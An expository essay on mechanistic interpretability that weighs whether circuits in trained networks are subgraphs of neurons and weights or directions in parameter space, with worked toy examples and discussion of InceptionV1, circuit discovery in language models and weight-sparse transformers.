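# Circuits in Trained Neural Networks: Subgraphs or Directions in Parameter Space

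## Weights, activations and two ways to pick out a part of a network

A neural network is a mathematical function built from simple units and a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure finds the weights, and the finished network comes with no explanation of how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to provide one. Its researchers commonly say that a trained network contains circuits, which are parts that each carry out one piece of the computation, such as detecting a curve in an image or working out which bracket to close.

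Researchers disagree about what a circuit is. In the older view, it is a subgraph, meaning some of the network's units and the weights that connect them. In the newer view, it is a direction in the space of all the network's weights, and may have a small component from every weight. The simplest network that shows how the two views are related has four weights.

### Neurons, weights and training

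An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The output is the neuron's activation. Many neurons also add a constant, called a bias, to the sum before applying the function. A common choice of function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as its input. Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU between them, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication.

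Suppose a network has one input x, one output, and two hidden neurons (neurons between input and output). The input reaches neuron 1 with weight 1 and neuron 2 with weight −1. The output adds the two activations, each with weight 1. The network therefore computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, the absolute value of x. At x = 3, the activations are 3 and 0, and the output is 3. At x = −2, they are 0 and 2, and the output is 2.

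Training alone can produce this arrangement. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a network with three inputs and six hidden neurons to output the absolute value of each input. After training, each input had one neuron that responded to its positive values and another that responded to its negative values.

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For the |x| network, it could be the average squared difference between the output and |x|. Gradient descent computes, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The procedure doesn't reserve any weight for a task. It also doesn't force a unique solution, since the network still computes |x| if you double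 neuron 1's input weight and halve its output weight.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each position in the text, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers apply ordinary neurons to each position separately.

### Features, ablation and superposition

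A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a candidate feature's activation should predict the presence of the property, and the feature should causally affect what the network does.

The usual test of the causal condition is ablation, which means removing a part, or replacing its value, to see whether the output changes. If neuron 1 of the |x| network is set to zero, the output becomes ReLU(−x), which is still correct for negative inputs but is 0 for all positive ones. A researcher could instead substitute neuron 1's average activation, which is 1/4 if the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The output is then 1/4 + ReLU(−x), which is wrong for every input except x = 1/4. Both replacements are standard, but they suggest different roles for neuron 1. Bushnaq, Braun and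 colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, consider it an advantage of ablating weights that researchers don't have to choose a replacement activation.

A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic, and is harder to interpret than one that represents a single feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) found many single-feature neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1, but also one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Another example from the same network suggests how polysemantic neurons may arise. One layer has a dedicated car detector, which responds to wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, which has no such detector, the car feature is spread across several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

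Olah and colleagues called this superposition, a term that now means storing more features than there are neurons by using overlapping directions. This is possible because a space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in the features that overlap with it. If features are rare, they seldom occur together, so there is little interference.

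Elhage and colleagues observed this tradeoff in small trained networks. When features occurred often, a network with five features and two dimensions represented only the two most important features. When features were rare, it represented more than two, in overlapping directions. They found a similar effect in networks trained to compute absolute values. Each absolute value takes two neurons, so forty hidden neurons can compute twenty if no neurons are shared. When a forty-neuron network was trained on a hundred inputs that were rarely active, individual neurons helped compute the absolute values of several inputs.

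### Two senses of "direction"

So far, we have used the word "direction" for both activations and weights. These are different spaces, and treating them as the same causes much confusion.

Each layer has its own activation space, with one axis for each neuron. A point in this space gives the neurons' activations on a particular input, so it changes with the input. In the |x| network, the hidden layer's activation space is a plane, where the input 3 maps to (3, 0) and the input −2 maps to (0, 2). A direction in this space is a combination of neurons, and a direction along an axis corresponds to a single neuron. When researchers describe features as directions, they mean directions in activation space.

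Parameter space has one axis for each weight in the network. If the weights of the |x| network are listed in the order (input weight 1, input weight 2, output weight 1, output weight 2), the network is the point (1, −1, 1, 1), called its parameter vector. This point is the same for every input and moves only when the network is trained or edited. A direction in parameter space is a way of changing many weights together in fixed proportions. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) consider parameter space the natural place to look for the parts of a network, because gradient descent adjusts the parameter vector.

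In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, a direction in the activation space of any one MLP layer is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each neuron, while a direction in parameter space is a list of about 67 million, one for each weight in the model.

Researchers use both kinds of direction to change a model's behaviour. A steering vector is a direction in activation space, which they add to a layer's activations while the model runs. A task vector is a direction in parameter space. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) computes one by subtracting a model's original weights from its weights after extra training on a task. Adding the task vector to the original weights gives the specialised model, while subtracting it makes the original model worse at the task with little change on others.

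*Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a fixed vector to a layer's output is the same as adding it to the layer's biases, so steering is a special kind of move in parameter space. But not every move in parameter space is equivalent to adding a fixed vector to the activations. Raising input weight 1 of the |x| network from 1 to 2 raises neuron 1's activation by 3 when x = 3 but leaves it unchanged when x = −2, whereas a fixed vector would change it by the same amount for both inputs. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) also reports that changing weights and shifting activations play different functional roles, although the two tend to learn much the same update when trained together naively.

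Some pieces of a weight matrix read a single direction from the layer before and write a single direction to what comes after. Such a piece is one vector in parameter space, but it involves two directions in activation space, one on each side of the matrix. In the model Bushnaq and colleagues study, the matrix that leads out of an MLP layer contains about 2.4 million weights. Such a piece takes only 3,840 numbers to specify (3,072 to read and 768 to write), but it can contribute to all 2.4 million weights.

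### Every set of weights is also a parameter vector

The |x| network has two obvious parts, one through each neuron. The path from the input through neuron 1 to the output is a subgraph with three nodes and the two weights between them. It is also the parameter vector (1, 0, 1, 0), which keeps those two weights and sets the others to zero. A network with these parameters computes ReLU(x). The path through neuron 2 is (0, −1, 0, 1), and it computes ReLU(−x). The two vectors add up to (1, −1, 1, 1), the whole network. Ablating neuron 1 to zero has the same effect as subtracting (1, 0, 1, 0) from the network's parameter vector.

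We can turn any set of weights in any network into a parameter vector by keeping their values and setting all the other weights to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues use the same convention to treat a piece of one matrix as a vector in the full parameter space. So a subgraph of neurons and their connections is a special case of a parameter vector.

Keeping some weights and dropping the rest is a very special case of choosing a vector in parameter space. With four weights there are sixteen ways to do it, and the resulting networks compute only four different functions: |x|, ReLU(x), ReLU(−x) and zero. A neuron that loses either its input weight or its output weight contributes nothing. Parameter space contains infinitely many other vectors. For example, the vector (0.5, −0.2, 0.3, 0.9) has no zeros, so no small set of weights corresponds to it. A vector picked at random in the parameter space of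 the 67-million-weight model would almost certainly involve every weight.

Braun and colleagues make a related criticism of older methods that look for parts by masking, which means multiplying each unit or weight by a number between 0 and 1. Such masks favour parts that line up with single neurons or single weights, but there is no general reason to expect gradient descent to favour them too. Braun and colleagues instead look for parts called parameter components, which can share a weight in any proportion, even with opposite signs. For example, a weight of 1 could be the sum of 3 from one component and −2 from another. They concede that this is counterintuitive, but reply that standard ways of splitting up a matrix routinely do the same.

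The nodes of a subgraph can be features instead of neurons. When two features are each spread across many neurons, the connection between them combines many weights. A subgraph of such features therefore does not correspond to a simple list of individual weights.

Anyone who holds that circuits are subgraphs of neurons and weights can agree that they are also vectors in parameter space, but makes the further claim that a small, convenient family of these vectors is enough to describe them. That family is enough for |x|, and it is useful elsewhere because a researcher can list a few neurons and their connections, inspect them and switch them off. It works less well for the car feature on the dog neurons, because a set of weights that includes those neurons also includes some dog detection. The broader description allows for such cases, but it also allows for almost anything else, so a vector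 in parameter space must meet some further condition before it counts as a circuit.

### What hangs on it

Barez and colleagues note that removing one capability from a model while leaving the others alone may require finding the parts that encode it, and tests of outputs don't help with that. Editing a model can also require finding specific parts. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues altered a single piece of one matrix to push their model towards finishing emoticons as surprised faces. Braun and colleagues hope that knowing a network's parts could also let people monitor it for cases where it reaches an answer by an unusual route.

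There is some evidence that knowing which weights hold a piece of knowledge helps in removing it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted personal details of invented people in language models of 1 and 7 billion weights, and let the details of each group of people affect only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then scored methods for removing knowledge on whether they changed the right weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515. A simple method that was given the correct location scored 0.915, and the resulting model leaked the fewest addresses when the researchers tried to bring them back with further training. For phone and driver's licence numbers, the best existing method generally resisted this further training as well as the simple one did. But the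 researchers had confined the planted knowledge to a definite set of weights, which ordinary training does not do.

The results are poorer on models trained in the ordinary way. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tried four ways of locating a target before deleting it, two of which search for directions in parameter space. None clearly beat untargeted edits. In one test, on facts about film directors, deleting the located components lowered accuracy from 0.90 to between 0.66 and 0.70 before accuracy on neighbouring film facts began to fall. An untargeted method lowered it by about 0.70, though Proud and Fram did not check the side effects of removing that much. They attribute the poor results partly to training, which spreads related concepts across shared weights. The experiments were small, and they do not show whether a capability has no separable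 part of its own or has one that the methods failed to find.

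## Olah's definition of a circuit as a subgraph

The view that a circuit is a subgraph comes from *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay in which Olah and colleagues made three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions in a layer's activation space. The second is that weights connect these features to form circuits. The third, which they called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

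"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" described its three claims as "deliberately speculative" and compared them with three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Universality had the least support. Olah's team had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors recur in several image classifiers. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth texture on the other. The team called this evidence anecdotal. They also thought circuits research could survive without universality, though researchers might then have to study each important network from scratch.

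### Nodes, edges and the weight between two directions

The essay's glossary defines a circuit as "a subgraph of a neural network". Its nodes are neurons or directions, where a direction is a linear combination of neurons in one layer. Two nodes share an edge if they are in adjacent layers. If both nodes are neurons, the edge's weight is the ordinary weight between them. If they are linear combinations n1 and n2, it is n1 W n2ᵀ, where W is the matrix of weights between the two layers and n2ᵀ is n2 written as a column. In a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image, each edge has a small grid of weights, one for each relative position.

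Suppose each layer has two neurons, and the rows of W are (5, −5) and (10, 0), where each row lists one earlier neuron's weights to the two later neurons. Let n1 and n2 be the unit vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Then n1 W = (0.6×5 + 0.8×10, 0.6×(−5) + 0.8×0) = (11, −3). Multiplying by n2ᵀ gives the weight of the edge, 11×0.8 − 3×0.6 = 7. If n1 and n2 are both (1, 0), they represent the first neuron in each layer, and the formula gives the ordinary weight between those neurons, 5.

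All three nonzero weights contribute to the edge with weight 7 and to other edges. For example, the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to n1, has an edge to n2 with weight −4.

The edge weight describes the later layer's input before ReLU. If the earlier activations are (0.6, 0.8), the later neurons receive 11 and −3, which ReLU turns into 11 and 0. The strength of n2 is then 11×0.8 = 8.8, whereas before ReLU it was 7. With single neurons as nodes, ReLU acts on each node separately, so a positive input passes through unchanged. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) notes that combinations of neurons no longer line up with the activation functions, which makes the analysis "much messier".

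### Three circuits in InceptionV1

The best-studied circuit in InceptionV1 detects curves. A group of neurons in an early layer responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each most strongly to a different orientation. Their main inputs come from simpler curve detectors and line detectors. The edge from a simpler curve detector to a full one in the same orientation is a 5×5 grid of weights. The positive weights follow the shape of the curve, so the simpler detector excites the full one if it fires at any point along the curve. Simpler detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve. The pattern of weights rotates with the detector's orientation.

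If you know what the two nodes respond to, you can read from the weights how the network computes one from the other. Olah's team tested this by building curve detectors by hand. In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah described a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) showed these neurons artificial images of curves and found that they respond roughly as InceptionV1's learned curve detectors do across a range of radii and orientations. The algorithm the team read from the weights is therefore enough to detect curves in roughly the way InceptionV1 does. The test can't rule out that InceptionV1's curve neurons also do something else, and Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

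Another circuit spans four layers and detects dog heads. Over three of these layers, InceptionV1 has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for those facing right, and each inhibits the other. Neurons that take positive input from both pathways then respond to a head facing either way. The network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, snout and fur, and the team was surprised that gradient descent had found something more sophisticated. The example suggests that a circuit can carry out recognisable logic over several layers.

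It also allowed a test by ablation. Olah reported that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks makes the network misclassify animals that face right. Olah and colleagues called circuits falsifiable because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. However, they noted that some parts of heads influence the later detectors without going through the left and right pathways, so the circuit as they drew it is only part of how InceptionV1 recognises a dog's head.

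The car circuit is the example that a graph of single neurons can't describe, because the layer after the car detector has no single neuron for cars. A graph of directions still has a node for the feature, which is a particular combination of the dog neurons that share it. Olah and colleagues also took the example as evidence about why polysemantic neurons exist. The network has a clean car neuron before it mixes cars with dogs, so the mixing probably isn't due to an inability to separate them. They suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks.

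### From examples to a general claim

To get from these cases to the claim that networks consist of circuits, we need four premises. The essay does not list them, but its method depends on all of them:

1. Each node has one meaning.
2. A researcher can interpret the weight on each edge by itself.
3. The small weights that a circuit diagram leaves out do not matter.
4. The parts that researchers have examined are typical of the rest.

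#### One meaning per node

When a circuit's nodes are neurons, they often don't meet the requirement of having one meaning each. Olah and colleagues noted that when a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them is effectively 25 connections that can't be considered individually. They hoped that researchers could "unfold" such a network into one whose neurons each have a single meaning, or train networks without polysemantic neurons.

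A neuron that seems polysemantic might instead respond to something its inputs have in common that people fail to notice. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, tested this in the image classifier AlexNet. They chose a filter (the convolutional counterpart of a neuron) that responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders. They then removed weights, keeping those that mattered most for the response to terriers, and repeated the procedure for cylinders. Each subgraph could lose many weights and still preserve its own response, but the response to the other kind of image broke down much sooner. The two subgraphs used the same weights in the first layer but diverged after that. When Hamblin and colleagues split the images at random instead, the two subgraphs overlapped heavily and behaved alike. So this filter does respond to two distinct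 features, and a largely separate subgraph computes each response.

Directions seem to make better nodes than neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers. A sparse autoencoder learns a set of directions such that each activation vector is approximately the sum of a few of them. The known curve neurons leave gaps between their orientations, and the autoencoder found curve features that fill several of them. It also split one neuron, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, into two single-curve features and a double-curve feature. The double-curve feature shrank when Gorton strengthened the penalty that favours sparse solutions. Gorton presented these as examples and did not survey the features systematically.

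More recently, *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argued that single directions are the wrong nodes for curves too. Orientation varies continuously, but a sparse autoencoder assigns a separate direction to each range of orientations. Fel and colleagues instead used blocks of directions, with up to 16 dimensions each, and found that a single block stays active for every orientation. As a curve turns through a full circle, the block's output traces a closed loop. Three periodic patterns, which repeat once, twice and three times per turn, account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. They concluded that the many separate curve features were an artefact of the earlier method. Their own method assumes that features come in blocks, but it doesn't force one block to cover the whole circle. If they are right, the edge n1 W n2ᵀ between two 16-dimensional blocks is a 16×16 matrix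 instead of a single number.

#### Reading one weight at a time

A weight between two nodes can be misleading if a ReLU lies between them, even if each node has only one meaning. Many of InceptionV1's neurons, including the curve detectors, sit behind a bottleneck, a narrow intermediate step that compresses the previous layer. Olah and colleagues computed their published grids of weights by multiplying the weights of the two steps together and ignoring the ReLU between them. Voss and colleagues often did the same, partly because bottleneck neurons tend to be polysemantic, but they gave an example where this fails. InceptionV1's boundary detectors respond to a change between fine and coarse texture in either direction, so neurons two layers back that respond to fine texture excite a boundary detector in some contexts and inhibit it in others. When the weights are multiplied together, these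 two effects cancel, and the neurons appear to have no connection to the detector.

The |x| network has the same problem. The path through neuron 1 has weight 1×1 = 1 and the path through neuron 2 has weight −1×1 = −1, so the multiplied-out weight from input to output is 0, even though the output depends only on the input. Voss and colleagues suggest measuring the gradient on particular examples instead, which for |x| gives 1 at x = 3 and −1 at x = −2. This recovers the connection, but its weight depends on the input. The other remedy is to keep the hidden neurons in the graph, which works only if we can interpret them.

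#### The small weights

Circuit diagrams usually show the largest weights and leave out the many small ones. Voss and colleagues asked how much the diagrams miss by doing this, and answered "We don't know". Hamblin and colleagues similarly asked what justifies leaving all the other connections into the car neuron out of the car circuit.

Hamblin and colleagues deleted weights without retraining the network, then measured how well a filter's activations still correlated with the original ones over 2,000 images. One AlexNet filter depends on 12,864 kernels, where a kernel is the grid of weights on one edge, but 13 of them were enough to produce highly correlated activations. The diagram of these 13 also suggested that the filter mainly detects a magenta dot, which is much simpler than its usual visualisation implies. When they kept only a small fraction of the kernels, some filters survived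 almost intact, while others degraded quickly. A high correlation over ordinary images also doesn't show that the deleted weights never matter, since they could be important for rare inputs.

The size of a weight was also a poor guide to its importance. Hamblin and colleagues preserved features better when they chose which kernels to keep by gradient-based scores, which estimate how much a feature would change without each kernel, than when they chose by weight size. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) likewise found helpful and harmful weights at every size. So researchers can sometimes safely ignore most of the weights, but they have to check which ones by deleting them.

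#### Whether the examples are typical

In the 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in the early layers. So the later layers, which contain the car feature, were mostly unexplored. Olah also wondered whether some features stay hidden because they are only small parts of many neurons. Gorton's extra curve features suggest that some do, even within the family of neurons researchers had studied most closely.

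I accept that InceptionV1 contains subgraphs that explain much of what some of its features respond to. The claim that the network consists of such subgraphs is much stronger, because they would then have to account for the remaining weights as well. The definition doesn't help decide whether this stronger claim is true, since any set of nodes with the edges between them is a subgraph. Olah and colleagues wrote of "tightly linked" features but did not specify how tightly. Later work on automated circuit discovery adds a criterion, usually that the subgraph should reproduce the network's output on some task.

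### Directions are already allowed

Olah's definition allows any direction in a layer's activation space to be a node, though critics sometimes assume that the nodes are neurons. Braun and colleagues object that masks favour parts aligned with single neurons or weights. This objection applies to graphs of neurons, but not necessarily to every graph that Olah's definition allows.

In the example above, we can delete the edge of weight 7 by subtracting 7 n1ᵀ n2 from W. This changes all four weights, taking the rows of W from (5, −5) and (10, 0) to (1.64, −7.52) and (5.52, −3.36), and n1 W n2ᵀ becomes 0. Deleting one edge from a graph of directions therefore means moving along a direction in parameter space.

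The edge from (0.8, −0.6) to n2 still has weight −4 after the deletion, because that direction is perpendicular to n1. But if the earlier layer stores a third feature in its two neurons, that feature can't be perpendicular to both of the others. If it lies along (1, 0), the deletion changes the weight of its edge to n2 from 1 to −3.2. When features are in superposition, you can't always remove one edge without changing others, even though the graph shows them as separate lines.

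The definition also assumes a list of nodes that each belong to one layer, so a feature spread over several layers has no node of its own. Edges join only adjacent layers, which is too strict for a transformer, where a layer can read what any earlier layer wrote to the residual stream. The more recent definition in Barez and colleagues drops this restriction. Its nodes can be features or whole components, such as attention modules and MLP layers, and its edges represent any flow of information between nodes. This covers transformers, but an edge no longer has to have a weight given by a formula. Researchers also still have to choose the nodes before they can describe a circuit.

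### Looser uses of the word

Many researchers now use "circuit" without having a graph in mind. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) credits Olah and colleagues for the term, but uses it for any "internal mechanism by which a neural network works". Each circuit in the paper maps inputs to outputs and has its own loss and parameter norm (the length of its parameter vector), but the paper doesn't specify the circuit's nodes or edges. *Easing Optimization Paths* (Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes, 2025) describes a circuit as a pathway that turns some inputs into a given output, and acknowledges that picking one out is "somewhat subjective".

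Barez and colleagues distinguish mechanisms from circuits. A mechanism is whatever organisation of activations and transformations produces a behaviour, and a circuit is one way to describe it, as a subgraph. If "circuit" is used loosely to mean any mechanism, the claim that networks contain circuits is hardly controversial, since something inside them must produce their outputs. But a circuit in that sense need not be a subgraph. For example, the two mechanisms that Varma and colleagues discuss could each have their own neurons, or they could be parameter vectors that both use every weight in the network.

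## Whether a network has one correct subgraph

Since Olah's definition counts any subgraph as a circuit, researchers need a further test to pick out the circuit for a particular task. In language models, they usually require that the circuit still do the task when they switch off the rest of the network. Whether only one subgraph passes this test depends on what the nodes are, how researchers switch off the rest of the network, and how they measure success.

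### How researchers find a subgraph

A standard test task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", a model should continue with "Anna" and not "Tom". To find the circuit for this task, researchers first represent the model as a graph whose nodes are its attention heads and MLP layers. Each node receives the outputs of earlier nodes through the residual stream, so it has an edge from each of them. GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads in each, has about 32,500 such edges. Researchers then cut edges and keep the ones that matter for the task. Cutting an edge replaces what the later node receives from the earlier one, without changing the weights. The replacement can be zero, an average, or the value from a different prompt. Using a value from a different prompt is called patching, or resampling if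 the prompt is random.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a short history of methods for finding circuits. In 2022, Wang and colleagues showed that a sparse subgraph of GPT-2 small accounts for most of its performance on IOI. A year later, ACDC automated the search by testing one edge at a time, working backwards from the output. Edge attribution patching replaced these tests with a single estimate from gradients, and more recent methods train a mask over all the edges at once. One of these, DiscoGP, also requires the circuit to work when every other edge carries zero.

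Researchers judge the result by three criteria. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define two of them with a score m, which could be how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one, averaged over many prompts. Let m(M) be the score of the whole model, m(C) the score when only the circuit is left running, m(rest) the score when only the circuit is ablated, and m(∅) the score when everything is ablated. Then

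behavioural faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside the circuit should be able to do the task. Suppose the whole model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0.5, the circuit alone 3.8, and the rest of the model alone 0.7. The faithfulness is (3.8 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.94 and the completeness is (0.7 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.06, so this is a good circuit by both measures.

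The third criterion is minimality, which means that no smaller part of the circuit would perform the task. Checking this exactly requires testing every subset, which is impossible for a graph with thousands of edges. In practice, methods reward small circuits and stop when they can't find a smaller one.

### Heads, neurons or learned features

Attention heads and MLP layers are convenient nodes because there are so few of them. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five language models, each with 234 to 1,188 heads and layers but more than 229,000 MLP neurons. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of nodes that mattered most as the circuit. They then measured what share of that circuit consisted of nodes that appear in the circuits of at least half of the examples. The median share was 88.6% for heads and layers and 3.9% for neurons.

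This seems to favour heads and layers, but the same ones turn up in the circuits for unrelated tasks. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so it isn't surprising that almost every task needs it. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but they vary so much across examples that there is hardly a common circuit to describe. Some of that variation may be legitimate, since two science questions can depend on different facts. Li and Subramani found a similar pattern for sparse autoencoder features in one of the models. Feature circuits were as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent across examples.

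Until recently, many researchers thought that neuron circuits would be too large to be useful, and that learned features were therefore necessary. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model must choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The parents". They found that earlier comparisons had wrongly used the output of an MLP layer, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together, instead of the neurons' own activations. Circuits made from the activations were about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons but not with the coordinates of the mixed output.

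A better way of estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model. A sparse autoencoder only approximates the activations, so a circuit made of its features needs an extra node for the error, which nobody knows how to interpret.

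The neuron circuits can also support multi-step explanations. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most cases.

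However, a subgraph needs edges as well as the 200 neurons. When Arora and colleagues pruned the connections among the 1,000 most important neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness, which is too many to read in a diagram. The 200-neuron circuit also contains only MLP neurons and leaves out the attention heads, which matter more for some tasks than for others. Li and Subramani found that ablating the neuron circuit for IOI had no effect on IOI, a task that had been explained with attention heads alone in an earlier analysis of GPT-2 small. And a small circuit on one narrow task doesn't show that its neurons have a single meaning. For example, the dog neurons in InceptionV1 could form a small circuit for cars if the test images contained no dogs.

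Learned features can also misrepresent the steps of a computation. *Cross-layer transcoders* are a popular learned replacement for MLP layers, and their features can write directly to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a toy network that computes logical functions through known steps. The transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gives the same output. A researcher who looked only at the resulting graph would conclude that the network skips the intermediate steps. Here the choice of nodes changes the computation that the circuit appears to perform, as well as its level of detail.

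### Networks trained to have few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers whose neurons have few connections, rather than looking for better nodes in an ordinary network. They trained the models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The edges of the graph are the nonzero weights, and the nodes are single neurons, single channels of attention heads, and the places where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream.

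The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task well. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicts code equally well. One task, closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, has a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP layer computes one value that detects an opening quotation mark and another whose sign depends on whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model predicts the closing mark.

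Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text, and checks whether the average is above a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail in two situations. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a flat list twice, while a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list only once. Both predictions were correct for the whole, unpruned model. This is better evidence than a faithfulness score, because the predictions were about inputs the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

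Even these circuits are connected to the rest of the network. The quotation mark circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that its four main components have. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 edges, and parts that the simplified description leaves out have 1,217 more.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, partly because the hardware for training neural networks is built for dense matrices. If the total number of weights stays fixed, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They don't expect such models ever to match the most capable models.

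I think these experiments show that researchers can train networks whose circuits are small subgraphs, but not that circuits in ordinary networks are small subgraphs. The training procedure prevents neurons from having many connections, so the results don't show whether neurons would have few connections without that restriction. The comparison with the dense model suggests they wouldn't, since it learned the same tasks with circuits 16 times larger.

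A defender of subgraphs could reply that the dense model runs the same circuits in a tangled form. A little evidence supports this. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps, called bridges, that translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. They then changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second experiment of this kind worked less well. If the reply is right, the dense model's counterpart to the sparse node is a direction in activation space, and changing it affects many neurons at once.

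The pruned circuits also may not describe the sparse models correctly. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on short stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the same pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, which was to continue sentences like "when leo went to the woods" with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. This took about 30 nodes to do with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she". The model had never learned the nonsense task, so pruning must have built the circuit out of parts that do other things.

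Drori also found nodes whose role changes when the rest of the network is removed. One node responds to male names in the whole model but to female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned one. In another circuit, an attention head that normally attends to the name spreads its attention evenly over the whole sentence. Drori replaced deleted activations with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits. Those circuits would also have been larger, with about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. The problem therefore lies with the pruning method and may not affect sparse training itself, but a circuit's small size is poor evidence that the network uses it.

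### Why several subgraphs can pass

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality together do not guarantee a unique circuit. Suppose three neurons each add 1 to a total, and the network answers "yes" if the total is at least 2. On an input that activates all three, any two neurons are enough for a "yes", but one alone is not. If we score only whether the answer is right, each of the three possible pairs is a minimal circuit with a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

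In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is in networks small enough to check every possibility. They call an explanation identifiable if only one candidate meets the stated criteria. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR (exclusive or), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every subgraph as a network of its own and found 85 that make no errors.

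They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fit the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 interpretations, an average of 535.8 per circuit. They also tried starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps when researchers intervene on them. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 places in the network that matched perfectly, and both algorithms had matches.

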